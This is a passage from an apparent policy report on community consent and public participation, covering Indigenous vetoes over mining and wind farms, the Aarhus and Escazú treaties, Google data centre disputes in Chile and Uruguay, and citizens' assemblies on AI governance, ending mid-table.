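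MiningWatch Canada's *Xinka People Say "No" to the Escobal Mine* (2025) reports that the Xinka refused consent on 8 May 2025 after a review of the mine's likely effects, and that their leaders faced harassment and threats during the review. The Xinka Parliament (2025) said the Xinka refused because the state had failed to protect their health, water, language and territory. It also held Pan American responsible for the conduct of the mine's previous owner, which had denied that the Xinka existed.

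The refusal has not settled the mine's future. The Xinka want it closed permanently, but Pan American still wants access to the mine, which ranks among the world's largest primary silver mines (The Northern Miner's *Xinka say 'no' to Pan American's Escobal*). Campaigners who delivered a petition to the company in November 2025 accused it of failing to report the refusal to shareholders and of treating the consultation as a negotiation to reopen the mine (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Concerned Citizens Deliver Petition with 6,000+ Signatures to Pan-American Silver Headquarters* (2025)). A year after the refusal, the American campaign group Earthworks was still waiting for the company to acknowledge it.

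Colombia's local votes on mining were open to every voter in a municipality, not just Indigenous people, and for a time they had more legal force than any consultation. A vote was binding if at least a third of the electorate took part and a majority agreed. Piedras voted almost unanimously against mining activities in 2013. In March 2017 Cajamarca rejected mining by 6,165 votes to 76, which threatened AngloGold Ashanti's exploration of La Colosa, a very large gold deposit. The company stopped work a month later and gave the vote as one reason. That June, Cumaral voted against oil extraction by a similar margin.

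An oil company challenged Cumaral's vote. In October 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that municipalities couldn't use such votes to ban extraction, because the subsoil belongs to the whole nation. It asked Congress to create another way for national and local authorities to coordinate these decisions. This was pre-emption by a court, which moved the power to refuse from the municipality to the national level and left voters who had relied on it with no equivalent.

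In Norway, Sami reindeer herders objected to two wind farms on their winter pastures on the Fosen peninsula but couldn't stop their construction. In 2018 the government declined a UN committee's request to suspend work on one of them. In October 2021, with the turbines already running, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the licences were invalid because the wind farms violated the herders' right to practise their culture. The court didn't say what should happen to the 151 turbines, and they kept running. The government apologised only after protesters occupied ministry buildings in Oslo in early 2023, about 500 days after the ruling. The herders settled in December 2023 and March 2024 for compensation and extra grazing land. The southern group also won a veto over keeping the wind farm in their area running after its licence ends.

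### What stopped each project

| Project | Legal power of those who refused | What stopped it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niyamgiri | Village assemblies considered their own claims, but the ministry took the final decision | A court order and a ministry that had already refused once | The mine never opened |
| Escobal | Suspensive right, won in court | A blockade and a court suspension, eight years before the formal refusal | Suspended since 2017, not permanently closed |
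| La Colosa | Binding local vote, until the 2018 ruling | The company withdrew after the vote | Exploration stopped in 2017 |
| Fosen | None before construction, then a court ruling | Nothing | The turbines still run, and the herders receive compensation |

Cajamarca was the only case in which people had a legal power to stop a project by refusing it, and even there the company withdrew before anyone had to enforce the vote. Timing also seems to have mattered. At Niyamgiri and La Colosa, the refusal took effect before anyone had built a mine. Escobal had already produced silver when a court suspended it. The Fosen herders objected before construction but could not prevent it, and the turbines were generating electricity by the time the Supreme Court ruled in the herders' favour. Gamu and Soendergaard likewise note that local movements are more likely to block a proposed industrial facility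 than to close one already operating.

Protest contributed to the outcome in most of these cases. According to the publisher's summary of Torres Wong's book on Bolivia, Peru and Mexico, social mobilisation, not prior consultation, is the most effective way to prevent extraction in fragile Indigenous territories. But people can get hurt in protests, as they did in Putumayo, and a community without allies or a road to block may not be able to mount one.

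The effects of investors and prices are harder to assess. The Church of England and Norway's state pension fund sold their shares in Vedanta, but the company kept pursuing the Niyamgiri mine for years afterwards. AngloGold faced years of further spending at La Colosa before it could earn anything, so the vote may have hastened a decision the company might have made anyway.

These cases became famous because they were long fights over something valuable, usually with lawyers and international campaigners. Hardly anyone hears about it when a company leaves after one hostile meeting, or when the bulldozers arrive a week after a community objects. The famous cases can therefore show how a refusal succeeds or fails, but not how often. Estimating that requires data from a place that records every application.

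### A veto in routine use

In Australia's Northern Territory, traditional owners have a standing veto over exploration on Aboriginal land, which covers about half the territory. The Australian Government's *Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Amendment (No. 3)* (1987) prohibits granting an exploration licence on Aboriginal land unless the federal minister and the local land council both consent in writing. A land council is a public body that represents the traditional owners, and it may consent only if they understand the proposal and agree to it. The federal government can override a refusal by declaring that the national interest requires the licence, but it appears never to have done so.

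In the five years from mid-2007, the Territory granted 133 exploration licences on Aboriginal land, and traditional owners, who have a veto, refused 123 applications. Because applications take years, the two figures don't cover exactly the same ones, but they suggest that owners agreed roughly half the time. In one year, the council for the southern half of the Territory consented to 35 applications and refused 15, while companies withdrew another 18.

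The veto hasn't ended mining either. Aboriginal land accounts for more than 80% of the value of the Territory's minerals, according to the Central Land Council's *Making mining agreements*. The Central Land Council and Northern Land Council's *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (2020) reports that every major mine in the Territory except one operates under agreements with traditional owners. The largest project in the southern region, the Tanami gold mine, operates under a 1983 agreement and employs almost 1,000 people.

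A refusal puts the application on hold for five years, after which the company can apply again. The owners can reopen talks sooner if they change their minds. The hold protects them from a company that returns every few months.

The main drawback is delay. The law allows 22 months for negotiation, but in the years up to 2012 the process took about 43 months on average when the owners agreed and 32 when they refused. Companies waited about 54 months from application to licence on Aboriginal land, compared with 9 months elsewhere. Critics conclude that the procedure is at fault, since the same land councils reach agreements much faster on other land. However, Aboriginal groups have no veto on that other land, and the Northern Territory's policy in 2020 was to fast-track exploration licences there without requiring any agreement. Delay is also not inevitable, since the Central Land Council completed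 negotiations for the Tanami gas pipeline, which crosses several groups' land, in nine months.

A more serious defect is that the owners can refuse only once, at the start. The 1976 law let them refuse exploration and, later, mining, but the 1987 amendments merged the two decisions. The Environmental Defenders Office explains that owners who let a company explore can't refuse the mine that follows. They therefore have to decide before anyone knows what is in the ground. Only about one exploration licence in 1,000 leads to a significant mine, yet the two sides must negotiate over a possible mine every time. A typical agreement with one land council is about 180 pages long, and 60 of those pages are about mining.

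Explorers understandably wanted the single decision, because a company that has spent millions on finding gold is in a weak position if the owners can then refuse the mine. An owner who held out could demand most of the profit. The same problem would arise if residents could refuse a city's cameras both before and after the pilot. The parties could reduce it by agreeing in advance which findings would justify a refusal at the second stage, and by keeping the first stage cheap.

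### Why governments and companies resist a veto

The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment studied Brazil, Colombia and Peru and attributes the gap between consent on paper and consent in practice largely to the power and interests of those involved, though some of their reasons still deserve an answer.

Public ownership of minerals doesn't rule out a local veto over access. The Northern Territory owns the minerals under Aboriginal land, apart from uranium, but the traditional owners can still keep explorers out. Governments argue that because minerals belong to everyone, a small community shouldn't be able to withhold them from the whole country. Colombia's Constitutional Court reasoned this way when it ended the binding local votes.

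Another worry is lost income, including for Indigenous people themselves. In the late 1990s, Australia's industry department argued that obstacles in the exploration and mining rules undermined Aboriginal economic development, which was an aim of the land rights law. The loss could be considerable, since in 2012 exploration licences covered about 9% of Aboriginal land in the Northern Territory and about 61% of other land there. The land councils reply that geology and economics matter more than the rules, and that several mines with agreements in place are idle because they are unprofitable.

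The land councils also blame the industry for some refusals. In a response to the government's minerals plan, the Central Land Council (2024) cited "woeful royalties", risks to sacred sites and badly managed old mines as reasons for some owners' reluctance. If that is right, companies could win more consents by offering better terms, and encouraging them to do so is one of the main purposes of a veto. A company might reply that owners who demand higher royalties are holding out for more money. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the owners don't have to explain a refusal. Requiring owners to give brief reasons would help companies improve their proposals, but it would also give companies something to challenge in court.

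Going ahead without consent can be worse for companies than an open-ended consent process, even though such a process offers little of the certainty they want before they invest. Escobal has stood idle since 2017, and the owners of the Fosen wind farms learned that their licences were invalid only after building the farms. The land councils say consent has spared companies years of mistrust and litigation in the Territory.

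More recently, governments have used climate policy to argue that a local veto could block projects the whole world needs. In the Fosen case, Norway's Supreme Court accepted that the shift to renewable energy was an important interest, but found that other ways to develop wind power would have harmed the herders less.

Torres Wong raises the opposite concern, that a community may consent to a project it should refuse. A poor community may accept a polluting mine because it needs a clinic or a road, and the pollution then spreads to people who never agreed to it. She wants neutral experts to assess the environmental harm even when the community has consented. Similarly, if a district accepts an unsafe or unlawful AI system in return for money, a regulator should still be able to stop it.

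## Environmental access rights under the Aarhus Convention and the Escazú Agreement

Consultation is strongest where people can go to court over it, and two environmental treaties give them that right. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 has 48 parties, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, and the Escazú Agreement covers Latin America and the Caribbean. Both give the public access rights, which are rights to environmental information, to take part in environmental decisions and to challenge those decisions in court. Neither gives the public a veto, so an authority can approve a project that every neighbour opposes. But it has to consult them first and give its reasons, and a court can cancel the approval if it fails to do either.

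### From a request for information to a court case

If a company wants to build a large waste incinerator beside a town, Article 4 of the Aarhus Convention lets anyone ask a public authority for environmental information about it without giving a reason. The authority normally has a month to answer, or two if the request is complex. It can refuse on listed grounds such as commercial confidentiality, but must interpret them narrowly. Commercial confidentiality doesn't cover emissions data that matters for protecting the environment, so residents can find out what the incinerator would emit.

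Article 6 of the Aarhus Convention gives the public a part in decisions on listed activities, including large incinerators and combustion plants with a heat input of at least 50 megawatts, and on other projects for which national law requires an environmental assessment with public participation. The authority must tell the people concerned about the application early, show them the relevant documents free of charge and allow them reasonable time to comment.

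Article 6(4) of the Aarhus Convention requires public participation while "all options are open". The Compliance Committee, a group of independent experts who examine whether states follow the convention, interprets this literally. Albania chose the site of a power station near the port of Vlora before the public had a say. The Committee held that participation at later stages couldn't make up for this, even with a full environmental assessment. Complaints about late participation are common enough that a digest of the Committee's cases by the EEB, a network of European environmental groups, has a separate heading for participation after construction has started or finished (EEB, 2026).

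The rule also applies when an authority reconsiders an existing plant's operating conditions. The Committee found the Netherlands in breach because it allowed the Borssele nuclear power station to run until 2033 without ever giving the public a chance to argue for closing it sooner. The equivalent decision for AI is whether to renew a contract.

The authority must take due account of the outcome (Article 6(8)) and publish its decision with reasons. Article 9 lets people go to court over a refused request for information, the approval itself or a breach of national environmental law. In a challenge to an approval, the court can examine both the procedure and the substance. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements can sue without showing that the project violates an individual's rights. The proceedings must be fair, timely and "not prohibitively expensive".

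Members of the public can also complain directly to the Compliance Committee. The committee can't cancel a permit, but it reports its findings to the Meeting of the Parties, where the member states decide whether to endorse them.

### What "due account" requires

The Committee explained what "due account" means in a case about a housing development in Murcia, Spain. It held that an authority must seriously consider all comments but doesn't have to accept every one, since comments often conflict. The written decision has to discuss how the authority took the comments into account. An authority that routinely rejected comments without explanation would breach the convention. In another case, the Committee stated that the duty to take due account of comments doesn't give the public a veto, and that a project can go ahead without the local community's acceptance.

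In this kind of consultation, a good technical objection counts for more than a large number of opponents. Suppose 900 people comment on a proposed incinerator. 850 say they don't want it, and 50 point out that the company modelled the incinerator's pollution with wind data from an airport 40 kilometres away. The authority can answer the 850 in a paragraph, but it has to respond properly to the objection about the wind data, because a court could find that an approval based on the wrong data was unlawful.

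This favours people who can produce technical objections. Researchers have repeatedly found that education, gender, ethnicity and age affect who takes part in politics, and few people take part effectively in environmental procedures. A well-organised suburb may therefore get a planned incinerator redesigned when a poorer town, equally exposed to the emissions, would not.

### What Escazú adds

The Escazú Agreement has been in force since 22 April 2021, according to ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. It follows the same sequence as Aarhus but gives more help to people who would struggle to use their rights.

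| Step | Aarhus Convention | Escazú Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Information on request | One month, or two for complex requests (Article 4) | 30 working days, with a possible extension of 10 (Article 5) |
| Information that states publish unasked | Article 5 | Article 6 |
| Participation | Early, when all options are open (Article 6) | From the early stages, with support for vulnerable groups (Article 7) |
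| Effect of comments | Due account, and a decision with reasons | Due consideration, and an explanation of how the authority used the comments (Article 7) |
| Access to a court | Sufficient interest or an impaired right, with easier access for environmental organisations (Article 9) | Broad right to sue, and measures that make harm easier to prove (Article 8) |
| People who speak out | States must not let anyone suffer penalties or harassment for using their rights (Article 3) | States must prevent, investigate and punish attacks on environmental defenders (Article 9) |

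The measures on proof can include reversing the burden of proof. If residents say that a factory will dry up their wells, the owner may have to show that it won't, instead of the residents having to pay for a hydrologist.

*Escazú Agreement COP4*, by the Argentine environmental organisation FARN, describes the agreement as the first treaty to recognise explicitly the need to protect environmental defenders. This protection matters for participation as well as personal safety, because people who expect threats or prosecution won't come to a hearing. The parties to Aarhus have since set up a rapid response mechanism and appointed a special rapporteur whom defenders can ask for help.

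### The states that judge themselves

Sebastian Bechtel, a lawyer at the environmental law group ClientEarth, considers the Aarhus Compliance Committee arguably the most effective body of its kind, though overburdened (Bechtel (2025), in *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*). States have changed their laws after its findings. In 2010 the Committee found that environmental court cases cost too much in the United Kingdom. In 2013 England and Wales capped the amount a losing claimant normally has to pay the other side in such cases at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation.

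Other findings have taken much longer to have any effect. A 2015 complaint concerned people's inability to challenge the European Commission's approval of government subsidies that may break environmental law. The Committee found against the EU in 2021, and the Meeting of the Parties was due to decide on the finding in November 2025. The parties have few ways of forcing a state to comply. They can suspend its special rights under the convention, as they decided to do when Belarus dissolved an environmental group, but Belarus then left.

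The November 2025 meeting in Geneva exposed a weakness in this arrangement. A Council of the EU note (2025) records that the meeting adopted more than 30 decisions and that there were concerns about the compliance mechanism. *Near rebellions and underhand tactics at Aarhus Convention* (Langrand, 2025) reported clashes over attempts led by the EU and the UK to rein in the convention's oversight bodies. The Committee's chair threatened to resign if the parties elected the EU's nominee to the Committee. Before the meeting, the UK had indicated that it would refuse to endorse a finding that it fails to consult the public routinely on draft environmental laws (Solicitors Journal, *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*). Legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg believe that both the Committee and the mechanism for defenders were under threat at the meeting.

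The EU has 27 of the 48 votes when every party attends, enough to block any decision put to a vote, including one on its own compliance. The parties have so far decided by consensus, which also gives a state under criticism a lot of influence. An independent committee is much less effective when the states it criticises decide what happens to its findings.

Escazú's newer Committee to Support Implementation and Compliance can also receive complaints from the public, but is meant to help states rather than punish them. The parties last met in Nassau in April 2026, where they took ten decisions and set up a working group on access to environmental justice, according to ECLAC's *COP 4 of the Escazú Agreement Approves Key Decisions* (2026). They also approved guidelines for national plans to carry out the agreement and extended the committee's mandate by a year (UN Caribbean). The next meeting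 is in April 2028. Earlier meetings mostly built institutions, and Landmark Chambers' *The Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* describes the Nassau meeting as the first to focus on putting the agreement into practice. An opinion article, Dialogue Earth's *The Escazú Agreement is a powerful promise yet to be fulfilled*, criticizes much of what happens in such forums as being done for the photographs.

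### How much the rights constrain authorities

German court statistics are the best evidence that access rights work in practice. In a count commissioned by the German Advisory Council on the Environment, environmental associations at least partly won about half of their lawsuits decided between 2013 and 2016, a far higher share than claimants usually win in German administrative courts. These results show that authorities make serious legal mistakes and that judges are willing to act on them. The success rate can't be applied to all permits, because the associations can afford only a few dozen cases a year and pick strong ones.

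The threat of a lawsuit can also influence decisions that never reach a court. Suppose proper consultation takes an authority six months. If the authority skips it, there is a 40% chance that someone sues and a 50% chance that the claimant then wins, which would delay the project by 36 months. The expected delay is 0.4 × 0.5 × 36, or 7.2 months, so an authority that wants to finish quickly should consult. This incentive disappears if lawsuits become too expensive for most people and the chance of one falls to 10%, because the expected delay is then only 1.8 months. It also disappears if the chance stays at 40% but the authority can repair its mistake in 12 months, which reduces the expected delay to 2.4 months.

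Authorities can often correct their mistakes. Under German law, a court that finds a correctable defect in a permit usually suspends the permit until the authority has fixed it, rather than annulling it. For example, environmental associations sued in 2012 over the deepening of the river Elbe, which lets larger ships reach Hamburg, and a court halted the work. In 2017 the Federal Administrative Court found faults in the plan, including in its provision for a rare plant. The authorities corrected the plan, dredging began in 2019, and the court dismissed the remaining challenges in 2020. The associations won better protection for nature and a delay of about six years, but they had wanted to stop the deepening.

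Some defects don't even lead to a suspension. In a 2013 case about flood defences at Altrip on the Rhine, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to uphold a decision despite a procedural fault if the decision would have been the same without it. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the fault made a difference. The rule sensibly protects decisions from lawsuits over trivial errors, but it's a problem for public participation, because an authority that had already made up its mind would always have decided the same.

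Delay can also let opponents block a lawful project, a power the treaties don't give them. In 2015 Apple announced an €850 million data centre in Athenry, in the west of Ireland. The planning board approved it in 2016 and the High Court dismissed local residents' challenges in 2017, but they appealed, and Apple abandoned the project in May 2018, citing the delays. Such a system should therefore set deadlines for the courts as well as for the authority. Quick judgments protect lawful projects from delay and residents from developers who build while a case is pending.

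### Google's data centre in Cerrillos

In Cerrillos, a municipality in Santiago, a resident won a court case over a Google data centre. A rule change later exempted Google's replacement project from the kind of assessment she had fought over.

Google's subsidiary applied for approval of the data centre in July 2019, under the shorter of Chile's two forms of environmental assessment. It planned to use up to 169 litres of groundwater a second, or about 5.3 million cubic metres a year, to cool its servers. The judgment of the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), Santiago's environmental court, describes the review that followed. Residents asked for public participation in August 2019, but the Environmental Assessment Service, or SEA, refused because the request was late. In January 2020 the national water authority objected that the company hadn't ruled out significant harm to the aquifer. The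 SEA asked the authority to clarify in early February, and within days the authority concluded that the project would probably make no difference, because others seemed to have been using the same water rights already. The SEA's regional commission approved the data centre on 24 February.

The municipality and a group of residents sued. In February 2022, while the case was pending, Google proposed to cool the servers with air instead of water. The municipality and 13 residents then withdrew, as Climate Case Chart's *Municipality of Cerrillos Google Data Center v Evaluation Commission* recounts, and only Claudia Fuentes continued. The company argued that she had moved away and that the dispute over water no longer mattered. The court rejected both arguments because she had lived in Cerrillos when she first challenged the permit, and the permit still allowed water cooling. The SEA had replied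 that air cooling needed no assessment, but that reply hadn't changed the permit.

On 26 February 2024 the court annulled the permit in part. The law didn't yet require an assessment to consider climate change, but the court held that this one had to cover the worst case, including a warmer and drier climate, because the aquifer was so vulnerable. It sent the assessment back to the SEA and suspended the rest of the permit until the SEA had finished. This was a suspensive right won in court, meaning that Google could still have built the project after completing the assessment. In September 2024 Google instead gave up the permitted project and promised to redesign it from scratch with air cooling (Knobloch, in *Potential environmental impact*).

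Google had proposed air cooling two years before the ruling, although some later news reports credit the court with the redesign. The lawsuit may have prompted the proposal, along with the drought and the bad publicity. The ruling prevented Google from building under the old permit, so the company had to go back to the SEA with a new project.

By then, a decree published in January 2026 had raised the thresholds above which a project like this needs an environmental assessment. The table combines figures from Roa Núñez's *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones* (2026) and OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026).

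| Reason for an assessment | Old rule | New rule | Google's new project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored diesel | More than 80 tonnes | More than 1,000 tonnes | 695.9 tonnes |
| Power line | More than 23 kilovolts | More than 23 kilovolts and longer than 2 kilometres | 400 metres long |
| Electricity generation | More than 3 megawatts | Unchanged | 120.25 megawatts, which the SEA didn't count because the generators are for backup |

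On 16 October 2026 the SEA decided that the $200 million project needed no assessment, as BioBioChile's *SEA resuelve que Google no debe pasar por evaluación ambiental* (2026) also reported. Google only had to submit a query asking whether the assessment rules applied. Roa Núñez reports that environmental groups and lawyers had already written to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, complaining that this procedure involves no public participation, relies only on the company's own information and lets nobody else challenge the result. They also pointed out that the decree raised the thresholds only for storing fuel, which data centres do, and not for producing it.

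Google can fairly reply that the new cooling units use no water, since water was the residents' main complaint. But the project still has 44 diesel generators, and no public body has to assess its noise, heat and fuel together. In November a local group, MOSACAT, asked the regional government to pay for an independent study (El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026)). The case matters beyond Cerrillos because Chile has 36 data centres in operation and another 34 planned (Belaich's *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (2026)). Puente Alto, another municipality in the capital, has asked the SEA whether a data centre there will undergo an assessment, and its mayor doesn't want a repeat of Cerrillos (CNN Chile's *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos* (2026)).

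Chile belongs to the Escazú Agreement, whose principles include non-regression, meaning that states shouldn't weaken existing protection. Critics of the decree can cite this principle, but the agreement largely leaves states to decide in national law which projects need an assessment. Aarhus would probably have protected the residents better, because its list of activities is part of the treaty, so a government can't raise the threshold of 50 megawatts of heat input by decree. Generators of this size would far exceed that threshold, provided the authority counted backup generators.

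### The water figures in Uruguay

When Google planned a data centre in Canelones, Uruguay, near Montevideo, Daniel Pena, a researcher at the University of the Republic, wanted to know how much water it would use. The environment ministry treated the figure as confidential, so Pena went to court and obtained it. The data centre would need 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, roughly what 55,000 people use at home.

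The figure drew wide attention in 2023, when a drought had left Montevideo with salty tap water. Google later changed to a smaller, air-cooled design and began building in 2024. As in Chile, nobody can say how much of the change was due to the lawsuit and how much to the drought. But Pena only had to show that the public was entitled to the figure, which is much easier than proving that the project was harmful or that the ministry had assessed it badly. The figure also gave people something specific to object to while the design could still change.

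### What an equivalent for AI would need

Both treaties cover environmental decisions, so they can apply to the data centre that runs an AI model but not, as such, to the model's use. A resident of Canelones can ask how much water the servers need, but neither treaty entitles a benefit claimant to ask how often a fraud-scoring model running on those servers is wrong. Other laws may help the claimant, but the EU AI Act, for example, doesn't require deployers to consult anyone in their impact assessments.

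An equivalent for AI would first need a list of the deployments it covers. Cerrillos shows the risk of defining them by a technical threshold, which a government can quietly raise or a deployer can stay just below. For a welfare office, it would be better to include any system that helps decide whether to stop or investigate someone's benefits, whatever the system's size. The list should be in a statute, and an independent body should decide doubtful cases.

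Access to information would have to cover the contract, the test results and the error rates for different groups of people. Suppliers will often call these trade secrets. Under the Aarhus rule on emissions, a company may keep its production process secret but must disclose its emissions. A similar rule for AI could let a supplier keep its code confidential but require it to disclose how often the system wrongly flags people.

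The office would have to let the public participate before it signs a contract, while it can still decide to hire more caseworkers instead. It would have to do so again before a major update and at renewal, as the Committee's decision on Borssele implies. The office would then publish its decision with an answer to the main objections. If claimants had pointed out that the model confuses irregular wages with undeclared income, the office couldn't just reply that it had noted their concerns.

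The right to sue should extend to organisations, because claimants may never learn that a model scored them and can rarely afford a lawyer. A cap on legal costs would also help. Courts should be more willing to suspend a deployment while they hear a case. In Cerrillos, the court refused an early request to suspend the permit because it saw no imminent, irreparable harm. An office can switch on a scoring model in a day, and thousands of people could lose their payments before the court rules.

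People who challenge environmental permits can also rely on pollution limits and strict protection for certain species and habitats, which a court can measure a permit against. AI law has fewer such standards. Discrimination and data protection law supply some, but a judge has no legal limit to apply to a model that wrongly flags 8% of honest claimants. Without one, a lawsuit could mostly establish that the office consulted badly, and the office could consult again and keep the model. A legal limit on wrongful flags would make the right to sue much more useful.

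Complaints should go to a committee whose findings neither the deployers nor the governments that buy from them can vote down. Claimants would also need protection from retaliation, since they depend on the office they are criticising. Fear of an extra investigation could keep them quiet, even though they face nothing like the violence against environmental defenders in Latin America.

Rights like these would suit a hospital system that ranks emergency patients, where a public veto is hard to justify. Patients' groups could use them to expose a bad test or a missing comparison before the hospital relied on the system. Claimants facing automated fraud scoring have a stronger case for a veto. Access rights would give them better information and a way to challenge unlawful decisions, but the office could consult them properly, answer every objection and still lawfully switch on a system that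 nearly all of them reject.

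## Citizens' assemblies on AI and what governments and companies did with their advice

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lot, so that the group resembles the population, and give them time to study a subject before they make recommendations. People who respond to an ordinary consultation choose themselves, and they tend to be angrier than their neighbours or to have more time or education. Governments, charities and AI companies have all put questions about AI to such assemblies and similar groups since 2020, but they nearly always kept the right to ignore the answers.

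### How an assembly works

Organisers usually select an assembly's members in two random draws. Suppose a city wants an assembly of 100 people on live facial recognition. It writes to 20,000 randomly chosen residents, and 800 volunteer. A quarter of the city's adults left school at 16, but only a tenth of the volunteers did, so picking 100 volunteers purely at random would produce about 10 members who left school at 16. The organisers instead draw 25 members from the 80 volunteers who left school at 16 and 75 from the other 720. They balance age, sex and district in the same way.

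The second draw can only correct for what the organisers measure. They probably don't know how much the volunteers trust the police, and 96% of the people they wrote to didn't volunteer. Paying members and covering childcare bring in some people who would otherwise stay at home.

The members then meet for several days or weekends. They read a briefing with arguments on each side, question experts and people with direct experience, and talk in small groups with a facilitator. Because the briefing can influence the result, organisers often have it checked by an advisory board whose members hold opposing views. Finally, the assembly members draft recommendations and vote on them. No one has to reply unless a law or promise made beforehand requires it, and often there is none.

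In Fortune (2023), political theorist Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, argued for using selection by lot in AI governance. They cited an OECD count of close to 600 exercises that used this method, on all subjects. Neither Landemore nor Tang is a neutral observer, since Landemore has advised OpenAI and Tang's ministry ran the best-known assembly on AI.

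### Panels in Britain, Belgium and Canada

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council in 2020. Its 50 members considered what is acceptable in the use of biometrics, technologies that identify people by their faces, voices or fingerprints. The question was unusually open because members could answer that some uses were unacceptable altogether. The institute says they heard evidence over 60 hours of workshops. It had called for a moratorium on facial recognition the year before, so it had to work harder to show that the evidence was balanced.

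The Council mainly concluded that biometrics need a strong legal framework, the British site Interface reported. The institute had also commissioned an independent legal review, led by the barrister Matthew Ryder, which found the existing law fragmented and ineffective. Neither the Council nor the review could require the government to act. In May 2025 Britain still had a patchwork of laws on biometrics instead of a single law, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*.

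The Council had more effect on a regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023) describes how the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, went back to the members in November 2022 for their views on its planned approach to biometrics. Thirty took part. Biometric Update reported that they thought the regulator had made significant progress on their earlier concerns but doubted that it could enforce its guidance, and that they suggested new laws. This second meeting was valuable because members could compare what they had asked for with what the regulator proposed, whereas most panels dissolve before there is a proposal to compare.

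The People's Panel on AI was much smaller. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, brought 11 people from across England to London in the week of the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. They followed news from the summit, attended public events around it and questioned experts. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) lists their recommendations, beginning with a global governing body for AI. The panel had no official place at the summit, and no government had to respond to it. The United Nations has since started a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is a forum for discussion with no governing powers.

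Belgium's panel had an official sponsor but came too late to affect the main decision. Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in early 2024 and invited 60 residents, chosen by lot, to spend three weekends, starting in February, on what the EU should do about AI. EU negotiators had already reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could advise on how to apply the Act and on later policy, but it couldn't change who holds power over a high-risk deployment. Under the Aarhus rule on early participation, the panel would have met at least a year earlier.

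Canada held assemblies on online speech between 2020 and 2022. They recommended a digital services regulator, an ombudsperson and more transparency about decisions made by algorithms, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In 2024 the government introduced an online harms bill that would have created a similar regulator and ombudsperson. The bill lapsed without becoming law when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

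### Taiwan's assembly and the fraud law

Advocates cite Taiwan's assembly most often because a law followed within months. On 23 March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity". Fake advertisements in which deepfaked celebrities recommend investments were a prominent example of the problem. The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, fewer than one in a hundred. It chose participants from the respondents by age, sex and region, and 447 people attended, in 44 small groups.

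The assembly was a deliberative poll, a method in which participants answer the same questions before and after discussing them. Members spent one afternoon on it, far less than the weekends that other assemblies take. The results are in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*:

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change, in percentage points |
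|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| The government should bear the main responsibility for it | 86.2% | −1.0 |
| Heavy fines for platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Suspending AI systems that break the standards until they pass a review | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 55.6% | −27.5 |

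The last row is good evidence that deliberation matters. An ordinary poll would have found 83% support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms, but a few hours later a third of those supporters no longer backed the idea. We can't tell from the figures alone whether members realised that fraudsters could use the disclosures or the briefing made the objections sound stronger than they are.

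The first two rows show a weakness in the questions. The session was meant to help people choose whether the platforms or the government should have the main responsibility, but large majorities gave it to each, so a minister could quote the result in support of either policy.

The participants were also much better educated than Taiwanese adults overall. About 88% had a college or graduate degree, compared with roughly half of all adults, and the ministry's statistical weighting adjusted for sex, age and region but not education. This matters for fraud because less educated people may be more exposed to scams or have less to invest, and might have different views on who should pay.

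According to Tang, individual groups produced the ideas that later became law. The next table compares these ideas with the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, in force since 31 July 2024, and its draft regulations, as described in *Taiwan*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

| What a group proposed, according to Tang | What the Act and regulations contain |
|---|---|
| Label every social media advertisement a probable scam unless someone trustworthy has digitally signed it | Platforms must verify who advertisers are, for example by digital signature, and disclose it |
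| Make a platform pay the victim's full loss from an unsigned scam advertisement | A platform that breaks the rules is liable for the damage together with the advertiser |
| Slow down the connection to a platform that ignores its liability | The authorities can restrict traffic to a platform that doesn't comply, or block it |

The resemblance is close, but the law is milder. A platform isn't automatically liable for a victim's loss if it follows the rules, which include removing a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of official notice. Fines can reach NT$100 million (about US$3.2 million).

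It is harder to say how much the assembly caused. Its four official topics concerned self-regulation and the use of AI to analyse and verify content, and none was about compensating victims. The cabinet approved its package of fraud bills on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly, according to the Taipei Times' *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*. That is little time to draft a package that also covered money laundering and police surveillance, so officials had probably started earlier. At the time, the Ministry of Digital Affairs described the members' views only as "important references" for policy, in *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly*.

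Tang credits the assembly with more, saying that it gave the legislature a comprehensive set of proposals when no party had a majority, and that legislators passed them without delay. This is plausible, because an assembly can help a minority government by showing opposition legislators that a measure is popular with ordinary people, even if officials had already thought of it. Tang also reports that deepfake impersonation scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. If so, the law probably worked well, but this doesn't show where its contents came from.

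Taiwan's assembly had influence because the government wanted to act and the public wanted the same thing. Rejecting platform liability would have been the real test of the members' power, and nobody knows what the ministry would have done in that case.

### Exercises run by AI companies

Companies have consulted more people than governments have, on narrower questions.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | What the company changed |
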